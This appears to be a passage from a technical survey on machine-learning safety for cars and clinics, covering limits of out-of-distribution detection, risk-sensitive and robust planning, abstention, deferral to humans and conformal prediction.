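Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to any use of an ordinary classifier to detect inputs from a different distribution. Feature-based methods measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and methods based on class scores measure whether its label is in doubt, but neither is the same as coming from a different distribution.

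In one experiment, a network trained on images of airplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy. When the network was shown dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, because it had never needed to tell the two apart. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

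A classifier can also be uncertain about images like those it was trained on. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects from the dataset's list of classes, so more than one label would be correct. Methods based on class scores separated these photographs from images of classes outside the list with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Removing ambiguous images from a test set would improve a detector's results, but such cases would still occur on the road and in the clinic.

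Li and colleagues also estimated how well any feature-based detector could do. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and gave a linear classifier the features of familiar and novel images, labelled as such. No real detector has these labels, so they called the classifier an "oracle". On difficult data even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups, and Li and colleagues call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible error. "Irreducible" is a little strong, because the oracle could draw only a flat boundary and a curved one might do better, though no boundary could separate a dog from a cat if their features were the same.

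Even when a network's features contain the information needed to detect novel images, other features can obscure it. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which features vary, to familiar and novel images together. They kept whichever number of directions, from 32 to 256, gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the two vision transformers tested, closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. But choosing the directions required examples of the novel images. The 32 directions that helped with one novel dataset made detection worse on two others, so developers cannot use one set of directions for every kind of novelty.

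Modelling the density of familiar inputs directly has the same problem. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and novel inputs follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by the true density of familiar inputs gives −2 and 2 the same anomaly score, although −2 is almost certainly familiar, and achieves an AUROC of 0.86. Treating larger numbers as more anomalous achieves 0.92, but a designer would have to know that novel inputs tend to be larger. In their tests with real images, too, models that fitted the familiar data better were often worse at detecting novel inputs.

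### Ensembles, outlier exposure and scale

Estimates of model uncertainty, such as those from ensembles, may help detect unfamiliar inputs because candidate models should disagree where data are scarce. But Li and colleagues argue that this disagreement disappears as familiar data accumulate, even though novel inputs can still occur. They tested this with a Laplace approximation for the last layer of a network that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, the method became worse at detecting novel inputs, and its performance approached that of a single network.

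This is good evidence against last-layer methods but is less conclusive for whole networks. The experiment kept the features fixed, so the data had to determine only a small set of weights. In a full network, the training data may never determine some weights, such as those attached to the always-black corner pixels in Izmailov and colleagues' study. Dietterich and Guyer also expect only modest gains from ensembles unless the members learn different features.

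Outlier exposure trains a network to be uncertain on a set of sample outliers. It minimises

E_in[CE(f(x), y)] + λ E_out[CE(f(x′), uniform)]

where CE is the cross-entropy, the usual training penalty. The first term rewards correct labels on familiar images x, and the second rewards equal probabilities for all classes on outliers x′. The constant λ sets the balance. When Li and colleagues applied this to CIFAR-10, detection improved on most test sets of novel classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. Accuracy on known classes in changed conditions, such as blurred or noisy photographs, fell by more than 10%. For a car, this could mean detecting more strange objects but recognising fewer pedestrians in bad weather.

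Adding an "other" class has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in the "other" class but often misclassified hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. This may be why extra pictures of warts and cysts helped so little in the skin competition.

Larger models trained on more data are better at detecting unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the maximum logit of a ResNet-50 wrongly accepted 80% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, a test set of classes outside ImageNet's usual thousand. With ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a much larger network trained on internet-scale data, the figure was 45%. For photographs of textures, it fell from 54% to 34%. But Li and colleagues found that the larger network still had more than 5% irreducible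 error on ImageNet-OOD, and that the best practical method fell well short of the oracle.

Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, is more optimistic about scale and credits foundation models with major improvements. Even if a foundation model has never been trained on a Onewheel, it should have learned enough about wheels, boards and riders to represent one differently from a pedestrian or a bicycle. But he agrees that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty.

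Both positions attribute failures to features that the network never needed to learn, and Li and colleagues' own figures show that broader training reduces these failures. But some of the measured gain may come from training on the supposedly novel classes. ImageNet-OOD consists of pictures from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection on which developers trained some of the best-scoring networks. Detection improved sharply for these networks, while their ordinary accuracy hardly changed. A test on objects invented after training would be more convincing.

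### When detection is impossible to learn

The theory of ordinary classification gives guarantees that hold for any distribution, provided that the training and test data come from the same one. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that out-of-distribution detection has no such general guarantee. They call detection learnable for a given set of possible distributions if some algorithm A satisfies

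E[R(A(S)) − min_h R(h)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0

for every distribution in the set. S is a sample of n familiar cases, R is the expected loss on a mixture of familiar and novel cases, and the minimum is over the detectors h that the algorithm may choose from. So the algorithm has to approach the best available detector as n grows, without any novel examples.

Detection can fail when familiar and novel inputs overlap. Suppose a listed skin disease and an unlisted one can produce identical photographs. Whether to reject such a photograph depends on how common the unlisted disease is, and the training data contain no information about that. Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. For detectors based on standard fully connected networks, they showed that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images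 meet this condition, but a colour image of just 32 by 32 pixels has about 10^7,398 possible versions, so meeting it offers little practical reassurance. They concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) looked for assumptions that make detection possible and asked whether we can know in advance how many training examples would be enough.

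| Assumption about familiar and novel inputs | Learnable? | Can the number of examples be known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Not in general | – |
| A gap wider than τ between them | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and either group has a sufficiently smooth density | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| No overlap, and familiar inputs have a density and fill a convex region (one without holes or dents) | Yes | No |

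Even if familiar and novel inputs never overlap, a finite sample is not enough to tell them apart, because either kind could fill the spaces between training examples without changing the sample. If the two kinds are always at least τ apart, any input closer than τ to a training example must be familiar, so a detector can accept these inputs and reject the rest. As the sample grows, the accepted area covers more of the familiar inputs.

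This can take an enormous number of examples. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly over a ball 20 times as wide as the gap. Each example then covers at most one part in 10^d of the ball, where d is the number of dimensions. Covering most of the ball takes roughly 100 or more examples in two dimensions and roughly 10^512 or more with 512 features. Real images occupy a much smaller part of feature space. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that favourable properties of real data and of the test sets may explain why practical methods work better than the worst cases imply.

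### A guarantee for a chosen detection rate

A guarantee on detection is possible when unlabelled data already contain some novel items. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) start with a clean dataset of known categories and a contaminated one in which a fraction α of the items are novel, without needing to know which ones. In the insect survey, the contaminated dataset could be an unsorted sample from a stream, and scientists might have a reasonable estimate of α.

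An anomaly detector scores both datasets. Let F₀(t), F_m(t) and F_a(t) be the shares of clean, contaminated and novel items with scores of at most t. Because the contaminated data are a mixture,

F_m(t) = (1 − α)F₀(t) + αF_a(t)

and therefore

F_a(t) = [F_m(t) − (1 − α)F₀(t)] / α

Suppose α is 10%, and 96% of clean items and 87% of contaminated items score at most t. Then F_a(t) = (0.87 − 0.9 × 0.96)/0.1 = 0.06, so a threshold at t would miss 6% of the novel items. It would also reject 4% of the known ones. The algorithm uses the highest threshold at which the estimated share of novel items missed is at most a target q.

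With limited data the estimate can be wrong by some margin ε. Liu and colleagues proved that the algorithm detects at least a share 1 − q − ε of novel items, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each dataset has more than

n = ½ ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε²) × ((2 − α)/α)²

items. To guarantee 90% detection with 95% probability, using q = ε = 0.05, each dataset needs about 7,900 items if half the contaminated data are novel. It needs about 315,000 if 10% are novel, and 35 million if 1% are.

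The formula is conservative. In tests on artificial data with a target of 98%, the algorithm detected 97.5% of novel items on average and wrongly rejected 8.8% of known ones when each dataset had 10,000 items, 10% of them novel. It detected 71% of novel items when each dataset had only 100 items, 1% of them novel.

The guarantee limits missed novel items but not false alarms. Even a detector that assigned scores at random could detect 95% of novel items by rejecting 95% of all items. On six standard datasets, the algorithm wrongly rejected 3.6% to 26.9% of known items, and the rates were higher for images. If engineers know only an upper limit for α, they can use that instead, provided that novel items tend to score higher than known ones. But overestimating α lowers the threshold, which causes more false alarms. Overestimates of at most one percentage point raised the false alarm rate by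 1 to 34 percentage points.

The most restrictive assumption is that future novel items come from the same distribution as those in the contaminated data. This is reasonable for a stream where the same unlisted species turn up every year, but much less so for a road, where the next strange object may be unlike any in earlier recordings. Liu and colleagues also say that the guarantee does not suit settings with an adversary. Rare novelties make the required sample impractically large. If one recorded object in a million is novel, the formula requires about 3.5 quadrillion objects for the same 90% guarantee. A larger upper limit for α would reduce that number but cause more false alarms.

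Detection is easier when a system can wait for more data. Dietterich describes change-point detection, which compares the latest k inputs with the k before them and raises an alarm if their distributions differ. A hospital could use this to notice that a new scanner has changed its images, even if no single image looks unusual. But the alarm can be up to k inputs late, which can be too late for a car that has to respond to a single strange object.

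## Choosing an action when the model may be wrong

A car that detects an unidentified object in its lane must still decide whether to stop or drive on. Suppose stopping carries a loss of 1, in arbitrary units, while driving on carries no loss if the object is harmless, like an empty bag, and a loss of 100 if it is not. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility, which here means choosing the action with the lowest average loss, weighting each outcome by its probability. If the probability of harm is p, driving on has an expected loss of 100p, so the car should stop when p exceeds 1%.

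Suppose the car has two models of such objects. An optimistic model puts the probability of harm at 0.1%, and a pessimistic model puts it at 5%. If the two models have equal weight, the average is 2.55% and the car stops. If the optimistic model has 95% of the weight, the average is about 0.35% and the car drives on. The car stops once the pessimistic model's weight passes about 18%.

A worst-case rule judges each action by the model under which it does worst. Under this rule, driving on has an expected loss of 5, so the car stops regardless of how the models are weighted. This helps when the weights are wrong, as they can be when Bayesian updating converges on a false model. But it also means a single model can determine the action. If one model out of fifty had learned to classify leaves as rocks, the car would stop for every leaf.

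### Planning over several steps

A car can often slow down and look again. Suppose this adds a loss of 0.2 and always reveals whether the object is harmful, so the car stops only if it is. The expected loss is then 0.2 + p, where p is the probability that the object is harmful. This is about 0.23 with equal weights and 0.20 with weights of 95% and 5%. Both are lower than the expected loss from stopping or driving on, so the car doesn't need to determine which weights are right. Looking again is the best choice for any p between about 0.2% and 80%.

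Planners represent such choices as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and the rewards. A policy specifies what to do in each state, and the usual goal is the highest expected total reward. In a partially observed process, the car cannot see the state directly. For example, it may not be able to see whether a bag is empty. It keeps a probability for each possible state, and updates these probabilities, together called its belief, after every action and observation. The planner can therefore calculate in advance how much a second look would add to the expected reward. As Badings and colleagues note, no algorithm can find the best policy for every partially observed process, so planners rely on approximations.

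A Bayes-adaptive process treats the identity of the correct model as another hidden variable. A car that may be on ice can then brake gently well before a junction to test which of its braking models is right. But like other Bayesian methods, this process cannot discover a kind of surface that none of its models describes.

### Planning against an opponent

Robust methods do without weights. A robust Markov decision process gives each transition probability a range, and the planner looks for the policy π with the best worst case:

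max_π min_{M∈𝓜} E_M[G | π]

𝓜 is the set of all models within the ranges and G is the total reward. This amounts to a game against an imaginary opponent who picks the least favourable model. Suppose a pedestrian waits at the kerb with a probability between 50% and 80%, and steps out with a probability between 20% and 40%. The opponent cannot push the probability of waiting down to 50%, because stepping out would then need 50% too. The worst case is 60% and 40%. (Badings and colleagues use the same ranges in an abstract example.)

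Computers can solve such problems efficiently if the opponent chooses separately for each state and action, but this can make the plan too cautious. On a winding road, the opponent could make a crosswind blow from the left at one bend and from the right at the next, although the real wind is steady. Chow, Tamar and colleagues point out in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) that without the assumption of separate choices, the problem is generally NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known.

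Dietterich recommends giving the opponent a budget, because an unlimited opponent often leads to very poor solutions. Suppose a route through town has ten junctions, each of which normally takes one minute but may take three, while the motorway always takes 18 minutes. An unlimited opponent delays every junction, so the town route takes 30 minutes and the planner chooses the motorway. If the opponent can add only six minutes, the town route takes 16 minutes and the planner chooses it instead. The planner switches to the motorway when the budget exceeds eight minutes. Solving the problem for several budgets shows designers how much performance they give up for each level of protection.

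### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. With costs, and a fraction α of outcomes, the formula is

CVaR_α(C) = min_w { w + E[max(C − w, 0)] / α }

For the object in the lane, if p is below 10%, all the harmful outcomes fall within the worst tenth of outcomes. The CVaR of driving on is therefore 100p/0.1, or 1,000p, and the car stops when p exceeds 0.1% rather than 1%.

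| Rule | Cost of driving on, equal weights | Cost of driving on, weights 95% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 2.55 (stop) | 0.35 (drive on) |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 25.5 (stop) | 3.45 (stop) |
| Worst model | 5 (stop) | 5 (stop) |

Dietterich gives an example with rewards, where higher is better. Under an initial policy, the worst tenth of outcomes averages 3.06. The policy that maximises CVaR raises that average to 3.94, but gives up many of the best outcomes.

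Chow and colleagues proved that this kind of caution also protects against errors in the model. Let an opponent multiply the transition probabilities by factors δ₁, δ₂ and so on, whose product along any sequence of events is at most η. Then

CVaR_{1/η}(C) = max E[C under the altered probabilities]

With α at 10%, η is 10. The opponent can raise the probability of harm from 0.345% to 3.45%, which gives an expected cost of 3.45, the same as the CVaR in the table. Over several steps, the opponent has to divide the budget. It can multiply the probability of one bad transition by 10, or the probabilities of two in a row by about 3.2 each, but it cannot make the worst outcome happen every time.

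The protection covers only outcomes that the model already includes. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, note that multiplying a probability changes it only if it is above zero. If the car's model gives zero probability to an open manhole under the bag, lowering α will leave that probability at zero.

Finding the policy with the best CVaR is also harder than it first seemed. Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm meant to solve the problem for every risk level at once by treating the current risk level as part of the state. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gave a counterexample in which the algorithm chose actions it valued at 100, but their true CVaR was 0. The paper also showed that this loss has no upper limit. Godbout and Durand then proved that in some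 problems no single policy of this kind is best at all risk levels, and they advise developers to train for one chosen level. The equivalence between CVaR and planning against bounded errors still holds.

The same algorithm can also be too cautious. After a lucky run of events that the opponent would have ruled out, it plans for the worst possible outcome from then on. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) shows that a planner can instead improve the average outcome in such cases without worsening the CVaR.

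### Ensembles in driving planners

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, applied the worst-case rule to an ensemble. Each network learned from recorded driving to estimate q_k(y|x), how likely an expert would be to follow path y in scene x. The planner then chose

y* = argmax_y min_k log q_k(y|x)

Suppose one network gives swerving a likelihood of 0.9 and another gives it 0.0001, while both give braking 0.05. The worst-case rule chooses braking. Filos and colleagues also tried "model averaging", which averages the logarithms of the likelihoods and is equivalent to taking a geometric mean. This method is also quite pessimistic, because it gives swerving about 0.009 and so chooses braking, whereas a plain average would give swerving 0.45 and choose it.

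The planners were trained in one simulated town and tested on kinds of road that the town lacked. The table shows the share of trips completed without a violation. Each figure is based on 40 to 70 trips.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, most favourable network | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average of logarithms | 84% | 98% | 38% |
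| Ensemble, least favourable network | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Pessimism helped, but the worst-case planner still failed on most roundabouts. None of its networks had been trained on roundabouts, and choosing the most pessimistic network could not make up for that. Disagreement among the networks was more useful as a warning. Filos and colleagues measured it four seconds before the crash in 50 scenes and found it a useful predictor, while a single network's likelihood was not.

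Later work seeks uncertainty estimates that take fewer resources or give more information. *Mimir* (2025) criticizes ensembles as resource-intensive to deploy. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into possible paths, and treats the spread of those paths as uncertainty. A simple rule based on that spread improved driving in a simulator. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), each member of a sub-ensemble predicts a distribution of rewards. One of the paper's measures of model uncertainty is the variance of the members' estimates of CVaR (conditional value at risk), the average reward in the worst cases. This measure can capture disagreement about how bad those cases are, even between members that predict the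 same average reward overall.

A car can apply the worst-case rule to perception as well as planning. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) trained a Bayesian neural network to turn each observation into a set of states the car might be in. The controller then acts on the riskiest one, such as the shortest plausible distance to the car ahead. They tested this on cruise control in simulated rain and fog. Of 45 runs that had been unsafe, the method made 33 safe. Miao and colleagues think the other 12 may have failed because the true state was outside the estimated set.

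### Learned world models and language models

Some newer planners use a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, define it as a learned distribution

p_θ(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t)

over the next state, the next observation and the reward, given the current state and action. The planner tries out sequences of actions inside this model before choosing one. Errors accumulate on the way. If each predicted step is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, a sequence of 50 steps is right only about 36% of the time.

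*EpicWorldModel* (2026) runs one such network with different random noise and plans using the disagreement among the predicted futures as a measure of uncertainty. All the futures come from the same weights, so this measure can miss errors they share. Separately trained networks help only partly. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) describes an earlier finding that long imagined sequences in some world models drift towards situations the training data cover well. As this happens, the networks agree more and more while their predictions move further from reality. If those familiar situations are also the rewarding ones, the planner overestimates the reward its plans will bring. In the object example, an imagined drive might drift back to an ordinary empty road.

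Hidden objects cause a related problem. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) warns that the networks in an ensemble trained to predict the car's next observation may not disagree about vehicles the car cannot see. If a cyclist is behind a parked lorry, every network may correctly predict that the next image will show the lorry. A planner that slows the car only when the networks disagree would then not slow down for the cyclist.

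Language models can also plan, and they bring wide background knowledge to unfamiliar situations. *Before We Trust Them* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with text maps that had some squares marked as unknown. When every route crossed an unknown square, a model could either assume the square was passable and draw a valid path, or assume it was not and report that no path existed. GPT-5 gave a valid answer in 93% of 100 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 56%. Some of GPT-5's failures were paths with diagonal moves, which the rules forbade.

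In another task, a person had to escape a fire, and the prompt mentioned important thesis documents elsewhere in the building. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the exit 67% of the time and usually went for the documents otherwise, while GPT-5 and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the exit. Gemini 2.5 Flash's mistake was choosing the wrong goal, which better estimates of uncertainty about the building would not have corrected. These tasks did not involve driving, and stronger models have since replaced all three.

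### Uncertainty that nobody can quantify

All these methods start from models, ranges or budgets that somebody chose. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that this approach leaves out much of what makes an open world difficult. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Lehman and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise reward, deals only with risk. Its usual formalism assumes that the system will be used in the same world it was trained in, and that this world will not change.

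They also criticise how the standard objective handles time. It multiplies each later reward by another factor of γ, which is below 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a crash 50 seconds away counts 0.7% as much as an immediate one. The standard objective also doesn't reflect failures that many cars share. Suppose 500 identical cars each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about five cars fail each day. If rare weather causes the failures, all 500 cars may fail together on one day in a hundred. Both cases average five failures a day, so maximising one car's expected reward treats them alike.

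The economist Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they had a probability for every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues answer that a cave dweller with no concept of a computer has no basis for estimating when someone will invent the graphics processor. Friedman is partly right about choice, since a car that stops for an unknown object acts as if the probability of harm were above 1%. But we infer that number from the car's decision to stop, so it can't help an engineer decide whether the car should stop.

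Others expect more data and larger models to solve the problem. Lehman and colleagues accept that foundation models are useful in many open-world situations and that their failures are "a moving target", but argue that generalising from familiar cases is still the wrong response to some new ones. For example, it is wiser not to eat an unknown mushroom, even if it resembles several edible ones. A language model might learn that rule from text, and they concede that its training data probably include discussions of Knight's uncertainty, but they leave open how far this would help.

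Safe reinforcement learning methods such as CVaR and robust planning account for more than average reward, but an experimenter still has to choose the training environments, the rewards and the measure of risk. Lehman and colleagues, like Dietterich, warn that optimising against the listed risks can make a system more vulnerable to others.

Lehman and colleagues suggest learning from evolution, which keeps many different strategies and lets unforeseen events eliminate the bad ones. Developers could train a variety of driving policies that all work in ordinary traffic, then discard those that fail on unusual test cases. But people or language models would have to think of the test cases, and filtering the policies on public roads instead would mean accepting crashes. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that robustness to unforeseen events may be impossible to formalise.

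The objection therefore limits what the formal guarantees prove, but it gives no rule for choosing between braking and driving on. Its most practical point is that some choices help in many unforeseen situations. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane carrying more fuel than its trip requires. Slowing down for an unknown object similarly leaves more time to react, whatever the object turns out to be.

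### Causal models and redundancy

Dietterich suggests two further defences against what a model leaves out. One is a causal model, which represents the effects of interventions as well as which things occur together. For example, recordings may show that cars with hazard lights on are usually stationary. A planner that had learned only this correlation could wrongly predict that switching on the lights would stop a car.

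Causal models also carry over better to new conditions, provided that the causes stay the same. The braking distance on a level road is roughly

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, μ the friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 14 metres on a dry road with μ = 0.7 and about 33 metres on a slippery one with μ = 0.3. A car that can measure the friction can calculate the longer distance without ever having braked on that surface. The formula will still mislead it if something outside the formula matters, such as a downhill slope.

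Redundancy means having several ways to do the same job. Dietterich's example is SATzilla, a program that chooses among different solvers for logic problems. On a set of 1,490 problems with a limit of 1,200 seconds each, it solved 92%, compared with 80% for the best single solver. It does better partly because a solver's solution can be checked. A vision system has no such check, so using several classifiers does not by itself show which one is right.

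Dietterich therefore also wants systems to understand a concept in more than one way. He borrows an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who described an arch both as two upright blocks with a third on top and as something that makes a child change hands when pushing a toy car through it. To assess the object in the lane, a self-driving car could use a camera to examine its appearance, radar to measure what it reflects, and tracking software to check whether other cars drive over it safely.

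The benefit of using two detectors depends on whether they fail in different cases. If each misses 1% of dangerous objects and their misses are independent, both miss 0.01%. But if half of each detector's misses come from a shared cause, such as heavy rain, both miss about 0.5%, or 50 times as many. Since the networks in an ensemble often share errors, adding a different type of sensor may help more than adding another network. Stopping whenever either detector raises an alarm also causes more unnecessary stops. If each gives a false alarm for 2% of harmless objects, independently of the other, the car will stop for almost 4% of them.

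### When caution is dangerous

So far, stopping has had a fixed loss of 1. In fast traffic, stopping may cause a rear-end collision. If the probability of that is 2% and the collision also has a loss of 100, the expected loss from stopping is 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3. The car should then stop only if the probability of harm from the object exceeds 3%. With equal weights on the two models, the average probability is 2.55%, so driving on is now better than stopping.

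The action chosen by a worst-case rule can also reverse. Suppose the car's models of the driver behind give probabilities of a collision ranging from 1% to 10%. In the worst case, stopping has a loss of 11 and driving on has a loss of 5, so the rule selects driving on. It selects stopping only if the worst case is assumed for the object and not for the traffic. Slowing gradually may be better than either, but that also depends on how closely the next car is following. The same applies to handing over to a person or pulling in at the roadside, since each has its own risks.

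There is little evidence on the drawbacks of caution in practice. In Miao and colleagues' simulations, acting on the riskiest plausible state avoided 33 unsafe runs and made the corrected trips take only 2.8% longer on average. But trip time does not measure the danger to following drivers, and these were cruise-control scenarios chosen because the original system had failed in them. A fair test would also count unnecessary braking on ordinary trips, where nearly all unidentified objects are harmless.

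## Abstaining, asking a person and stopping safely

Abstention means declining to answer or act and passing the case on, for example to a doctor. When nobody can take over in time, a system needs a fallback, such as stopping. A car often has to carry out its fallback with the same sensors and software that caused the uncertainty.

### Chow's rule

The simplest rule for abstaining compares two costs. Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs 100, a right one costs nothing, and a doctor's review costs 5. If the program's leading diagnosis has probability p, the expected cost of giving it is 100(1 − p). A review is cheaper when

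100(1 − p) > 5, or p < 0.95

In general, the threshold is one minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. Engineers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. He is not the Chow of the CVaR results in the previous section.

The rule needs adjusting when some errors are worse than others. A lesion with a 96% probability of being a mole and a 4% probability of being a melanoma passes the 95% threshold. But if missing a melanoma has a loss of 1,000, calling the lesion a mole has an expected loss of 40, so the program should refer it.

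Chow's rule gives the lowest expected cost if the probabilities are right. Suppose a program reads 1,000 lesions, classifies 700 with an average probability of 98% and refers 300. It should make about 14 errors. At 100 per error and 5 per referral, the total cost is 1,400 + 1,500 = 2,900. Now suppose 20 of the 700 show psoriasis, which is not on its list of diagnoses. All 20 answers are wrong, which adds about 1,960 to the cost. Raising the threshold to 99% would send many more ordinary moles to the doctor, and would still miss any psoriasis that the program labels a carcinoma with 99.5% confidence. The rule can't catch confident errors because it relies on the same probabilities that are wrong. A separate anomaly score may catch some of them before the rule is applied.

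### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats every review as equally good. In learning to defer, the system also estimates h, the probability that the person will be right about this case. The expected loss from deferring is then 5 + 100(1 − h), so the system should defer when p < h − 0.05.

| Lesion | Program right (p) | Doctor right (h) | Cost of program's answer | Cost of deferring | Better choice |
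|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical mole | 98% | 99% | 2 | 6 | Program |
| Mole with an odd border | 80% | 95% | 20 | 10 | Doctor |
| Type that doctors often confuse | 80% | 70% | 20 | 35 | Program |

Chow's rule would send both 80% cases to the doctor. To estimate h, developers need past cases with both the correct diagnosis and the doctor's answer. They can train the classifier at the same time, with "defer" as an extra output, so that it concentrates on the cases doctors find hard.

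The estimate of h is least reliable for unfamiliar cases, because the records contain few cases of rare diseases and none of new ones. In the skin competition, dermatologists did better than the algorithms on the unlisted images but still got most of them wrong. Deferring to them was therefore better, but a system designed on the assumption that doctors are right 95% of the time would have greatly underestimated the remaining risk.

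The people whom driverless cars ask for help also make mistakes. In January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent whether the bus had active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and the US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating. Senator Markey's office (2026) had asked seven companies about their remote staff, and all of them claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office thinks the Austin incident casts doubt on this claim.

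A system also has to recognise when it needs help. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes experiments with a video game in which an agent has to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor. Using an ensemble or another standard detection method to decide when to ask for help worked no better than asking at random at the start of a level.

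One of the two best methods asked for help when the agent's preferred action had a low probability. The other had a random chance of asking at each step, so it asked mostly in long attempts. Plaut notes that random asking works only because running to the wall does no harm in this game. A car that is confidently doing something dangerous may not make a random request in time.

### Conformal prediction

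Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. For a skin classifier with a target of 90%, the steps are:

1. Developers set aside 99 labelled images that the classifier did not train on, called calibration cases.
2. They give each image a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the true diagnosis. A high score means the classifier did badly.
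3. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, q. With n cases and an allowed miss rate of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new image, the program lists every diagnosis k for which 1 − p_k is at most q.

Suppose q is 0.8, so the program lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. If it gives a lesion a 55% probability of being melanoma, a 30% probability of being a mole and little probability of being anything else, it lists melanoma and mole. If it gives a lesion a 97% probability of being a mole, it lists only mole. A clinic could accept the result when the program lists a single diagnosis and send all other cases to a doctor.

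The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the 99 calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The true diagnosis is in the set whenever that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%, and ties can only raise this probability. The guarantee holds even if the classifier's probabilities are wrong, although a poor classifier produces larger sets.

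The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases. If nine lesions in ten are moles and the rest are melanomas, sets that contain the correct diagnosis for 94% of moles and 54% of melanomas meet the target. Developers can avoid this imbalance by calculating a separate q for each diagnosis, which requires at least nine calibration cases of each. The guarantee also doesn't hold for just the cases that the program answers alone. If 60 of 100 sets contain a single diagnosis, and all ten sets that lack the correct diagnosis are among them, 17% of the single answers are wrong.

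The guarantee fails when the true diagnosis is not on the list, because no set can contain it. If 5% of patients have unlisted conditions and the sets cover 90% of the others, overall coverage is 85.5%. Sometimes no diagnosis reaches 20%, so the set is empty, which is a useful warning. But if the classifier assigns 97% to carcinoma for an image of psoriasis, which is not listed, the set contains only carcinoma and looks like any other confident answer.

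### Shifted cases and unseen classes

If the mix of cases changes in a known way, developers can weight the calibration cases to match. Suppose 90% of the calibration images came from dermatoscopes and 10% from phones, but a new clinic uses each half the time. Each phone image should count nine times as much as each dermatoscope image when the developers choose q. This assumes that a given image is as likely to show a melanoma at the new clinic as it was in the calibration set. The calibration set must also include some phone images, because weighting can't make up for a missing kind of image.

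Another extension adjusts the sets as cases arrive. After case t, the system updates its allowed miss rate:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(0.10 − miss_t)

Here miss_t is 1 if the last set missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers the allowed rate, which makes the next sets larger. Over a long enough run, about 10% of sets miss, whatever order the cases come in. This suits a car that predicts where other vehicles will go, because the outcome is known within seconds, whereas a biopsy result in a clinic may take weeks. The 10% is also an average over time, so many misses at the start of a snowstorm can be offset by very large sets later. If the truth is not one of the answers the system can give, even a set that contains all of them will miss.

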